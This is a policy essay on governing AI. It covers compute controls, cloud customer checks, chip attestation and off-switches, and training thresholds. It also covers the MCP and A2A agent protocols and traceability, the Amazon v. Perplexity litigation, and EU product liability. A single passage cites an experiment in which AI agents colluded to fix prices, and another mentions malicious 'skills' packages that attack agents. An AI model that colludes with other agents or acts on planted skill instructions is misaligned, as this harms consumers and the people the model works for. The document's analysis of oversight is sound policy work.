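Anyone can copy a model's weights for almost nothing, but running them takes chips, which somebody has to make, buy and plug in. Many proposals for controlling AI therefore concentrate on computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the standard case for this, based on four properties:

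1. Large AI projects are detectable, because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity.
2. Chips are excludable. Their owner can stop other people from using them, which is much harder to do with a published algorithm.
3. Computing power is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are.
4. The supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia, for example, had over 90% of the market for designing AI chips for data centres.

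These properties apply to large projects. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that controlling AI through computing power will work less well for small deployments, especially once people can download a model's weights. How much this matters depends on how small a machine can run a dangerous model.

### Fitting a model into memory

To run a model quickly, a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory. Each weight, or parameter, takes up a certain number of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte:

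memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train models at 16 bits per parameter. Users can round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but usually makes the models somewhat less accurate. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory.

| Parameters | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it at 4 bits |
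|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 64 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | One 32 GB home graphics card, completely full |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 7 H100s |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s |

The actual requirements are somewhat higher because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The largest open-weight models therefore run mostly in data centres, while smaller ones can run almost anywhere. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on home computers, where cloud companies cannot monitor their use.

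People can also run a very large model without data-centre chips by keeping it in a workstation's ordinary memory, but that memory is slower, so the model writes slowly. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses 32 billion per token, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits each, and the memory delivers 80 GB a second. The model can then write at most five tokens a second. That is fast enough for a phishing email, but an agent that had to write a million tokens to break into a network would need more than two days.

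Small models also catch up with larger ones. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on one top gaming graphics card scored as well on tests as the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The lag in real work is probably longer, since developers of small models may tune them for the tests. If the estimate holds, restricting data centres can keep a new ability off home computers for about a year.

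### What a cloud company could check

Renting 18 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $26,000 a month. A criminal group could afford that, but the cloud company could identify the customer and cut it off.

An American executive order of October 2023 called for know-your-customer checks on foreign customers of cloud companies, and for reports when one of those customers trained a very capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers who use computing power on the scale of the leading AI developers. A cloud company could keep records, check what customers declared and suspend those who broke the rules. It could also refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proved it had notified the government.

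President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the proposal lost its legal basis in the United States.

The cloud company could do most of this without reading the customer's data. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and sends a lot of data between them, a pattern that shows up in power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody had systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work.

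A cloud company could hardly overlook a training run of 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour it would cost about $140 million, and it would occupy 25,000 chips for nearly four months.

A customer could hide a large job by dividing it among several companies. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could in theory have been split into 58 pieces too small to attract attention. Cloud companies would have to share customer records to detect this. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected over the ordinary internet. Those models are tiny compared with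 Kimi K3, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models.

Know-your-customer checks would therefore work best on companies that train large models, and most of those companies are already well known. A criminal renting 18 chips would only have to show a passport and a payment card. If the passport was real, the records might help the police afterwards.

### What is ready to use

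Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, has rated how close 40 control mechanisms are to practical use. Half concern chips and data centres, and the other half, in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), concern inference. These are some of the ratings:

| Rating | Chips and data centres | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls, suspending cloud accounts | Counting tokens, identifying accounts, filtering answers, limiting use, suspending a deployment |
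| Near term | Know-your-customer checks, chip registries, checking a chip's location with software | Proof from secure hardware that a particular model ran |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, off-switches in chips | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Energy monitoring of each request for oversight |

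Ansari rates 15 of the 20 inference mechanisms as deployable, meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology. Most of the evidence comes from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Many of the 15 are therefore controls that hosted providers already apply to their customers, but the ratings do not cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

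*Beyond Training* also considers who might try to defeat each mechanism. It rates no mechanism as adequate against a government with strong technical abilities running the model itself. Controls outside the model, such as account checks, may still work after someone retrains the model to remove its refusals. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

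Ansari found that the chip and data-centre mechanisms an international treaty would most need are the least developed. Inspectors can already visit a data centre and count its chips, but they cannot reliably determine what those chips have been used for.

### Chips that report on themselves

Engineers hope to solve this with attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report that others can check. Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts, which work roughly as follows:

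1. Nvidia builds a secret key into each chip at the factory.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software carries a valid signature.
3. On request, the chip uses its key to sign a report about its state.
4. Whoever asked for the report checks the signature to confirm that the report is genuine.

A similar method could show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. The method can confirm that a chip is near the data centre where its owner claims to keep it. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or have a bad connection.

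More ambitious designs would let a regulator stop a chip. The chip would have an allowance of computing that ran down with use. If it didn't receive a new signed licence before the allowance ran out, it would stop working or, in one proposal, slow to 1% of its normal speed. A design by the researcher James Petrie puts 10,000 locks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would take up about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that locks so small could also resist attacks that alter the chip's voltage or measure its power use to extract secrets.

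Gomes thinks such controls would be better than restricting open-weight models. People could still download the models, which would preserve much of the value of open weights, and the chips would record large training runs and limit how much computing anyone could do without attestation. But a limit on computing affects only people who need a lot of it. Writing a phishing email takes less computing than almost any legitimate business use, so no sensible limit would prevent it.

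The chips would also have to resist tampering by their owners. According to Ansari, the H100's security features were designed for cloud customers who share hardware, and they don't protect the chip from someone who can physically open it. The protection may not need to be perfect. A government laboratory could probably defeat the locks on one chip, but defeating thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. Ansari compares this to nuclear inspections, which aim to detect cheating.

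Other governments may still refuse to buy chips that the United States can switch off. The American order that took Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026 will have made foreign buyers more cautious about such chips. Petrie and colleagues have suggested requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve each licence, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Chips already sold, and chips smuggled

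Nobody can add a circuit to a chip after it leaves the factory, so built-in metering would require new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the chips would then take about four more years to become widespread. If the work began in December 2026, metered chips would be widespread between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

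Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million, so rules for these three laboratories alone would cover a small part of the world's AI hardware.

Older chips will make up a shrinking share of the total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to another 2 million H100s. By the 2030s, a developer limited to chips from 2025 would have trouble training a leading model. But running an existing model takes so few chips that the old ones would be enough. A thousandth of the chips sold by the end of 2025, if they were all H100s, could hold about 1,100 copies of Kimi K3.

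Smuggling poses a similar problem. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. That many H100s would take more than a year and a half to do 10²⁶ operations, but they could hold more than 250 copies of K3. Export controls that let a few thousand chips through can therefore slow training while doing little to prevent the use of trained models.

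China also makes its own AI chips, which American controls on Nvidia would not cover. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. This suggests that Chinese developers still have a hardware disadvantage in training models, though this capacity is plenty for running them.

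### Training thresholds and cheaper training

Laws that use computing power to identify dangerous models need a threshold. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. The revoked American order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

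In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Anthropic would not have had to report most of its new models if the American threshold had still been in force, though many may have been above the European one.

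In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous commentator called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. If a leading model needs less computing power than people had assumed, more unmonitored groups have enough to train one. Another commentator replied that McCandlish had said "most", so the most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well have been above 10²⁶. The correction is fair, but a threshold that catches only one or two of a leading laboratory's models a year still gives poor warning.

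The threshold will also cover fewer models of a given capability each year unless regulators lower it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better methods make training about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ about 15 months from now. The cost of renting the chips would fall from $140 million to about $23 million after one year and $4 million after two. If regulators lowered the threshold to keep up, it would cover more and more universities and small companies.

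Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold by training a large model privately and distilling it into a smaller one, or by having a smaller model use more computing on each answer. *Beyond Training* points out that the existing thresholds count only the computing used in training, so they miss any ability gained from extra computing during use.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide limit on training compute that governments could use to pause AI development. The paper accepts that any fixed limit would soon be out of date, so it proposes that experts revise the limit whenever a developer reaches a known level of ability with less compute. This is better than a fixed limit, but the experts would be reacting to models that already exist, some of which might be available to download.

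OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories base limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects ability more closely than the number of operations does. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Outsiders also cannot estimate loss from a cloud bill, so a regulator would have to rely more on the developer's word.

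Another option is to monitor everything a company does with its chips. Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since a laboratory also needs it for experiments and for serving customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours, user and model for every job, and publish what share of its computing goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut this share from 66% to 20%. They think their basic method would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough to check a slowdown at a few large laboratories, but the logs would not show how people use models they have downloaded.

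### Bills in Congress

American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can get much the same benefit by renting them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreign customers who use restricted chips over the internet. In late June, lawmakers still described rented chips as a major loophole, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

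The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. This is one of the more practical hardware proposals, because the timing method needs only software on existing chips such as the H100. Location checks would help investigators notice that a shipment meant for Malaysia had gone somewhere else. They would not stop the chips from working, and a smuggler could evade them by keeping the chips offline.

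In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, and Gottheimer said the companies needed the legal clarity. A company might report a new customer who rented thousands of chips through a shell company, but it would have much less reason to report one who rented 18, paid on time and ran an open-weight model.

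## Specification studies: what agent protocols let anyone see, refuse or trace

A cloud company sees little of what an agent on its machines is doing, but the agent has to deal with other companies to get anything done. It may search a company's database, hand work to another company's agent or pay a shop, and each of these companies could keep a record or refuse the agent. The protocols that carry the messages partly determine whether an investigator could connect those records to a person.

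### How MCP and A2A work

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 so that developers would not have to write a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application with a tool. Without a common protocol, connecting ten applications to 100 tools would take 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs one piece of software, or 110 in all.

A company that wants agents to use its database runs an MCP server, which lists what the database can do. The user's application gives this list to the model, sends the model's requests to the server and passes back the answers. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, point out that the application can therefore ask the user for approval or block a request.

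Google introduced A2A in April 2025 so that one agent could give work to another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes its abilities and how to contact it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives progress reports and the finished work. The agent doing the task does not have to reveal its plans, tools or instructions. Companies like this because it protects how their agents work, but Xiong and colleagues note that it makes it harder to check what an agent did and to decide who is liable.

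Both protocols have spread quickly. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that put downloads of MCP's developer kits at more than 97 million a month in early 2026. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their clouds. But messages go directly between the companies involved rather than through a central company or foundation, so nobody can monitor all MCP or A2A activity from one place.

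### Buying two concert tickets

Suppose a fan asks a hosted assistant to buy two concert tickets. The assistant finds a ticket agency's agent through its agent card and gives it the job over A2A. The agency's agent then searches the venue's seat database over MCP, and a payment follows. The venue sells no more than four tickets to a customer, so it wants to know which customer placed each order.

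| Step | Who has a record | Who can refuse | How the link to the fan can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fan makes the request | The assistant's provider | The provider | If the fan runs an open-weight model at home, no company has a record |
| The assistant finds the agency's card | Whoever hosts the card | The host, by removing the card | The host sees only that a computer fetched the card |
| The assistant delegates the job over A2A | The provider and the agency | The agency | The assistant may identify its provider but not the fan |
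| The agency's agent searches for seats over MCP | The agency and the venue | The venue, by rejecting the access token | The token may represent the agency |
| Somebody pays | The seller, the banks and the card network | Any of them | The agency may pay with its own card |

The card is the weak point at the second step, because an agent describes its own abilities and a swindler could publish a card in the agency's name. Xiong and colleagues list checking agent cards at scale among A2A's open problems.

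A service issues an access token after approving someone, and the holder presents it with each request until it expires. Developers traditionally had to register their software with a service before it could ask for tokens, so the service could find out who they were. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) explains that MCP has to connect clients and servers with no prior connection. Without registration, malicious software can more easily trick users into granting it access. MCP's maintainers have been working on remedies, including one in which software identifies itself by a web address where its developer publishes details about it.

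If the fan logs in to the venue's site and approves the agency, the venue can issue a token tied to the fan's account. But if the agency uses one account for all its business, 250 fans buying two tickets each look just like one scalper buying 500. MCP's security rules forbid a server to forward the token it received to another company's service, because a stolen token that works everywhere is dangerous. The credentials therefore change from one service to the next, and somebody has to record which new token belongs to which earlier request.

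To find the fan, an investigator starting at the venue would need the venue's record of the agency, the agency's record of the assistant's provider, and the provider's record of its customer. If each company had an 80% chance of keeping the right record, the investigator would succeed only about half the time. A2A's official Traceability extension gives a task a common label so that companies can match their records, but it is optional and does not stop anyone from altering a record later.

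Payments may make it easier to trace an agent to a person, because a bank usually knows whose card was used. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds a "mandate", a digitally signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to buy. A mandate for two tickets under $200 would help settle a dispute over an agent that bought ten. It would not cover actions that don't involve a payment.

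### Who runs the protocols

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, and MCP was one of its first projects. A2A joined the new foundation in August 2026.

The foundation's eight "platinum" members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stack reports that each gets a seat on the governing board. A vice-president of the e-commerce company Shopify represents the second tier of members. David Nalley of AWS became chair in February 2026. By then the foundation had 146 members, including JPMorgan Chase, American Express and Huawei.

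According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the project's own blog, the foundation's board decides on budgets, investments, member recruitment and the admission of new projects. Each project keeps full control of its technical direction, so the board cannot simply order MCP's maintainers to make every request carry a user's identity. It also cannot stop a criminal from using MCP, because anyone may implement a published protocol without joining the foundation.

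The board's members have more power through their products. In January 2026 MCP gained an official extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code added support. If the same companies agreed to support only tools that kept certain records, most toolmakers would probably comply, even though the protocol left the records optional.

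The Agentic AI Foundation has working groups on identity, traceability, security and regulation, and its members lead them. For example, the foundation's *Working Groups* lists a Shopify engineer as chair of the group on agentic commerce. These leaders know the subject best, but they work for companies that would have to pay for any new record keeping.

### What the specifications leave out

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares five specifications, as of June 2026, with six requirements for governing a group of agents. Besides MCP and A2A, it covers the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), an IBM design for negotiation between agents that has since been merged into A2A; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages without a central registry; and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the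 Ethereum blockchain.

They rated a requirement as supported if the specification fully provided for it, partial if it covered some of it, and absent otherwise.

| Requirement | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1. Membership: admitting and removing agents and giving them roles | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| G2. Deliberation: making and challenging arguments in turn | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
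| G3. Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| G4. Dissent: keeping minority views in the record | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| G5. Human escalation: rules for sending a decision to a person | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| G6. Audit: a log that shows tampering and allows a decision to be reconstructed | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

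None of the 30 ratings is "supported", but the first four requirements concern agents that make decisions as a committee. In the paper's main example, five agents debate and vote on whether a computer system meets a company's compliance rules. A venue trying to catch a scalper doesn't need its agents to vote, so those gaps matter less to it. Group rules could matter more if agents colluded, say by fixing resale prices. Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment in which a system of rules reduced collusion among AI agents from 50% to 5.6%.

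Human escalation and audit bear directly on oversight. The rating for escalation depends heavily on how the term is defined. MCP lets a server ask the user for information in the middle of a task, but Kang and Diponegoro don't count this as escalation because the specification has no rule for when a person must decide. Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, describe escalation to a human as part of what A2A offers. An agent can stop and ask a person under either protocol, but neither requires it to do so before an action such as spending $5,000.

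The audit result is more solid. MCP's messages are easy to log because they have a regular structure, but the specification does not require a log that would reveal tampering. ERC-8004 does better only because a blockchain keeps a public history of everything written to it.

Kang and Diponegoro assessed the specifications and deliberately left out what companies build on top of them. A bank, for example, can keep excellent logs of its agents' MCP requests without any help from MCP. This gap in the specifications matters most when a task passes between companies, since each may log different things in a different format. They estimate that A2A extensions could narrow the gap considerably within six to twelve months. A2A already allows such extensions, but by June nobody had proposed one for governance.

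### Proposals for identity and audit trails

InterSAGE, a design from a group led by Zhuotao Liu at Tsinghua University, is one of the most complete attempts to fill the gap. It would work alongside MCP and A2A, and it has four layers:

1. An identity card for each agent, with separate signatures covering its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs.
2. Signed statements of the agent's skills and tools, which other agents can check before dealing with it.
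3. Permissions that can shrink as a task passes along but never grow.
4. A signed log in which every entry depends on the one before, so that changing an old entry would be obvious.

With these in place, a swindler could not easily pose as the ticket agency. If the fan allowed two tickets, the agency's agent could not get permission for 500, even if the agency had misconfigured its software. The log would show which agent placed the order.

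However, the identity card still doesn't name the fan. It names the operator, which for a hosted assistant is the provider, so the provider would have to keep its own record of which customer gave the instruction. A scalper could also hire 250 properly identified assistants and have each buy two tickets with full permission.

Other designs cover parts of the same ground. The status column below distinguishes products in use from designs on paper.

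| Proposal or product | What it adds | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| InterSAGE | Identity, checked skills, shrinking permissions and signed logs | Design paper, with performance tests and deployment results left for later |
| BlockA2A | Identities and logs on a shared blockchain | Earlier framework from the InterSAGE group, which found that delays and fees limited its use |
| AIP | Tokens that combine identity, narrowing permissions and a history of the request | Published design |
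| OIDC-A | Standard fields for agents' identity and chains of delegation, added to an existing login system | Proposed extension |
| AgentMesh | Identity for running software, plus rules checked as agents act | Microsoft project with public documentation |
| AWS AgentCore | A registry of agents, access rules and activity logs | Commercial service in 15 regions |

Zou and colleagues compared InterSAGE with more than 50 related efforts and concluded that no other design combined all four layers, though they acknowledge that earlier work had anticipated each part. AgentCore is the product in the table with clear evidence of commercial use, and AWS reports that customers have gone on to run 17 agents within a year. A company can use its logs to find out what its own agents did, but those logs do not give an outsider a continuous record of a task that started with one company's assistant and ended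 at another company's database.

### Where control could gather

Because the protocols are open, control will probably concentrate in services that make them convenient or safe to use, such as registries, which list agents and tools. Zou and colleagues cite an attack that involved more than 800 malicious "skills", packages of instructions that people add to their agents, and a Cisco finding that 26% of the skills it examined had security weaknesses. A registry that screened its listings would therefore be popular. But an agent's owner can still publish a card on an ordinary website, so an agent that lost its listing would be harder to find but still reachable. Losing a listing would do the most harm if the leading assistants all searched the same registry.

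Companies can already control their own agents well through gateways, which sit between agents and the models and tools they use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page lists two free ones, agentgateway and Agent Router. A company can send all its agents' requests through a gateway, log them, and block any that break its rules, but nobody can force criminals to use one.

Identity issuers could become much more powerful if websites required signed credentials from agents. Certificate authorities already vouch for websites in a similar way, and browsers decide which authorities to trust. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers, and Symantec sold its certificate business. A few companies could likewise decide which agents websites accept, without owning MCP or A2A.

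The spam researchers found that payment networks are hard to replace, and a bank can decline a purchase no matter how the agent arranged it. Banks and payment networks could lose some of this power if agents start paying each other in digital currencies. Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, has joined the foundation alongside the card companies and banks.

Browsers and operating systems matter because an agent can bypass the new protocols by opening a web page, reading the screen and clicking buttons as a person would. Apple, Google and Microsoft could restrict which programs may do this on their devices, much as Apple restricts apps. But a developer can get around a browser's rules by making another browser, as Perplexity, an AI search company, did with Comet. The website's owner is then the last company able to refuse the agent.

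### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet includes an Assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that Perplexity was violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court in San Francisco temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. The court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed.

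The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges decided this was probably the customer. However advanced the Assistant was, they wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had taken the same view in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and the open AI research group EleutherAI joined.

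ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of Perplexity's Assistant, which takes screenshots of the Amazon page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity is therefore well placed to record the whole shopping trip, while Amazon may see what looks like the customer's own browser. The court's reasoning would better fit a program that made all its decisions on the customer's computer.

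The judges limited their decision to the hacking laws and the facts before them. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with one from 2007 about RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab concert seats. Ticketmaster won that case on several legal theories, so Amazon might still win on theories other than hacking. A footnote in the August ruling expressly leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

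On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September the court again left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relied on contract law instead of the law against hacking. The appeals court has therefore decided only that Amazon probably can't use the hacking laws to keep this agent out. The district court has yet to decide whether Amazon's contract terms can do so.

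On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began using a technical block against Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers saw a message saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment details. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

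Amazon's shop holds millions of people's card details, so security is a reasonable concern. But Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised suggestions on its pages, which has more to do with sales than with safety. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer. Amazon can support open protocols through its cloud business and still refuse other companies' agents in its shop, because a common format for requests does not oblige anyone to accept them.

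### Privacy and small developers

An agent that identifies itself is easier to trace and easier to exclude. If every agent had to announce its maker, Amazon could admit its business partners' agents and block the rest. Without such a requirement, a shop would struggle to tell a customer's assistant from a thief using a stolen password. The case for identification is therefore strongest when sites can refuse an agent because of its behavior but not because of who made it, a distinction that no general American rule makes.

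Full traceability would also expose a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. Someone might ask an agent to compare abortion clinics, debt advisers or divorce lawyers. If each request carried the person's name, dozens of companies would learn about the search, whereas someone browsing the same websites could often stay anonymous. It would be better to give each company a different code for the user and let only the identity issuer link the codes to a name, under a court order. That would have helped Kenneth Zeran look for whoever posted his number on AOL, but it would also make the issuer a tempting target for hackers and governments.

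A student who builds an agent can connect it to an MCP server today without signing a contract. Requiring audits, fees or membership of an approved list would cost Google little but could stop the student altogether. Although MCP's lack of advance registration causes security problems, it also keeps the system open to small developers.

The most reasonable compromise is to ask for more identification as the stakes rise. An agent reading a public timetable needs no identification. An agent that logs in to an account or spends money could show who operates it and what the user has allowed. A seller of dangerous chemicals should know who the actual buyer is, just as when a person places the order.

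This would also work fairly well for agents that people run at home on open-weight models. A user can give such an agent a new identity at any time, but if the agent orders a chemical, the seller can still require a name and address before shipping it.

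## Statutes and court cases: who can be held liable for harm done with AI

A seller who knows who ordered a chemical can help the police and anyone the buyer later harms, because victims can only sue people they can find. Victims also need a defendant who broke a legal duty and can afford to pay.

### Who can prevent harm, and who can pay for it

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With AI, that party depends on the harm. Only the developer can leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that doing so is cheap. But a hospital can usually protect its staff's accounts more cheaply than any developer can, by requiring a second login step.

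Making the right party liable achieves little if that party can't pay for the harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells a model that has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, so a $100,000 safety measure that removed the risk would be well worth buying. But the start-up can lose at most its $2 million, so its own expected loss is only $20,000 and it saves money by not buying the measure. It also has little reason to insure for the full $50 million, because much of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

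A criminal whom nobody can identify has little to fear from a lawsuit. One answer is Kraakman's gatekeeper liability, which places a duty on a third party who can pay. Governments can also require insurance or enforce safety rules before an accident happens. If AI starts running companies by itself, more defendants could be unable to pay. In July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give such firms corporate personhood, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). These firms might own very little unless the state also required them to hold capital or insurance.

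### The European directive on defective products

In the European Union, a person injured by a faulty kettle can claim from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies the same strict liability to software makers from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products that reached the market after that date, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) also includes those that reached it on the day itself.

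National governments have to write the directive into their own laws, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Austrian victims may therefore have to rely on the older rules at first.

Under the European Union's directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The preamble includes AI systems but excludes information and "mere source code". Model weights are closer to working software than to source code because a computer can run them with little else, but courts have not yet decided whether they count as products.

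A victim has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the victim shows is likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can't escape liability with a disclaimer in its terms of service.

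The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand must pay if the agent injures somebody, but not if it loses the customer's money. Businesses can't claim under the directive.

The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software only when somebody develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a model as a hobby would qualify. A company can't qualify merely by charging nothing, because the directive's definition of supply includes products given away in the course of business. Taking personal data in exchange for the software can also make the supply commercial, as IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes.

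Amazon and Moonshot would therefore struggle to use the exemption for Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, because these models support their commercial businesses. But both companies published the models' weights before 9 December, so a court would have to decide whether a copy downloaded after that date counts as a new product or still falls under the old rules.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to win claims based on a company's carelessness. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament that October in which Socialists and Greens called for a new law and the centre-right answered that the AI Act was enough.

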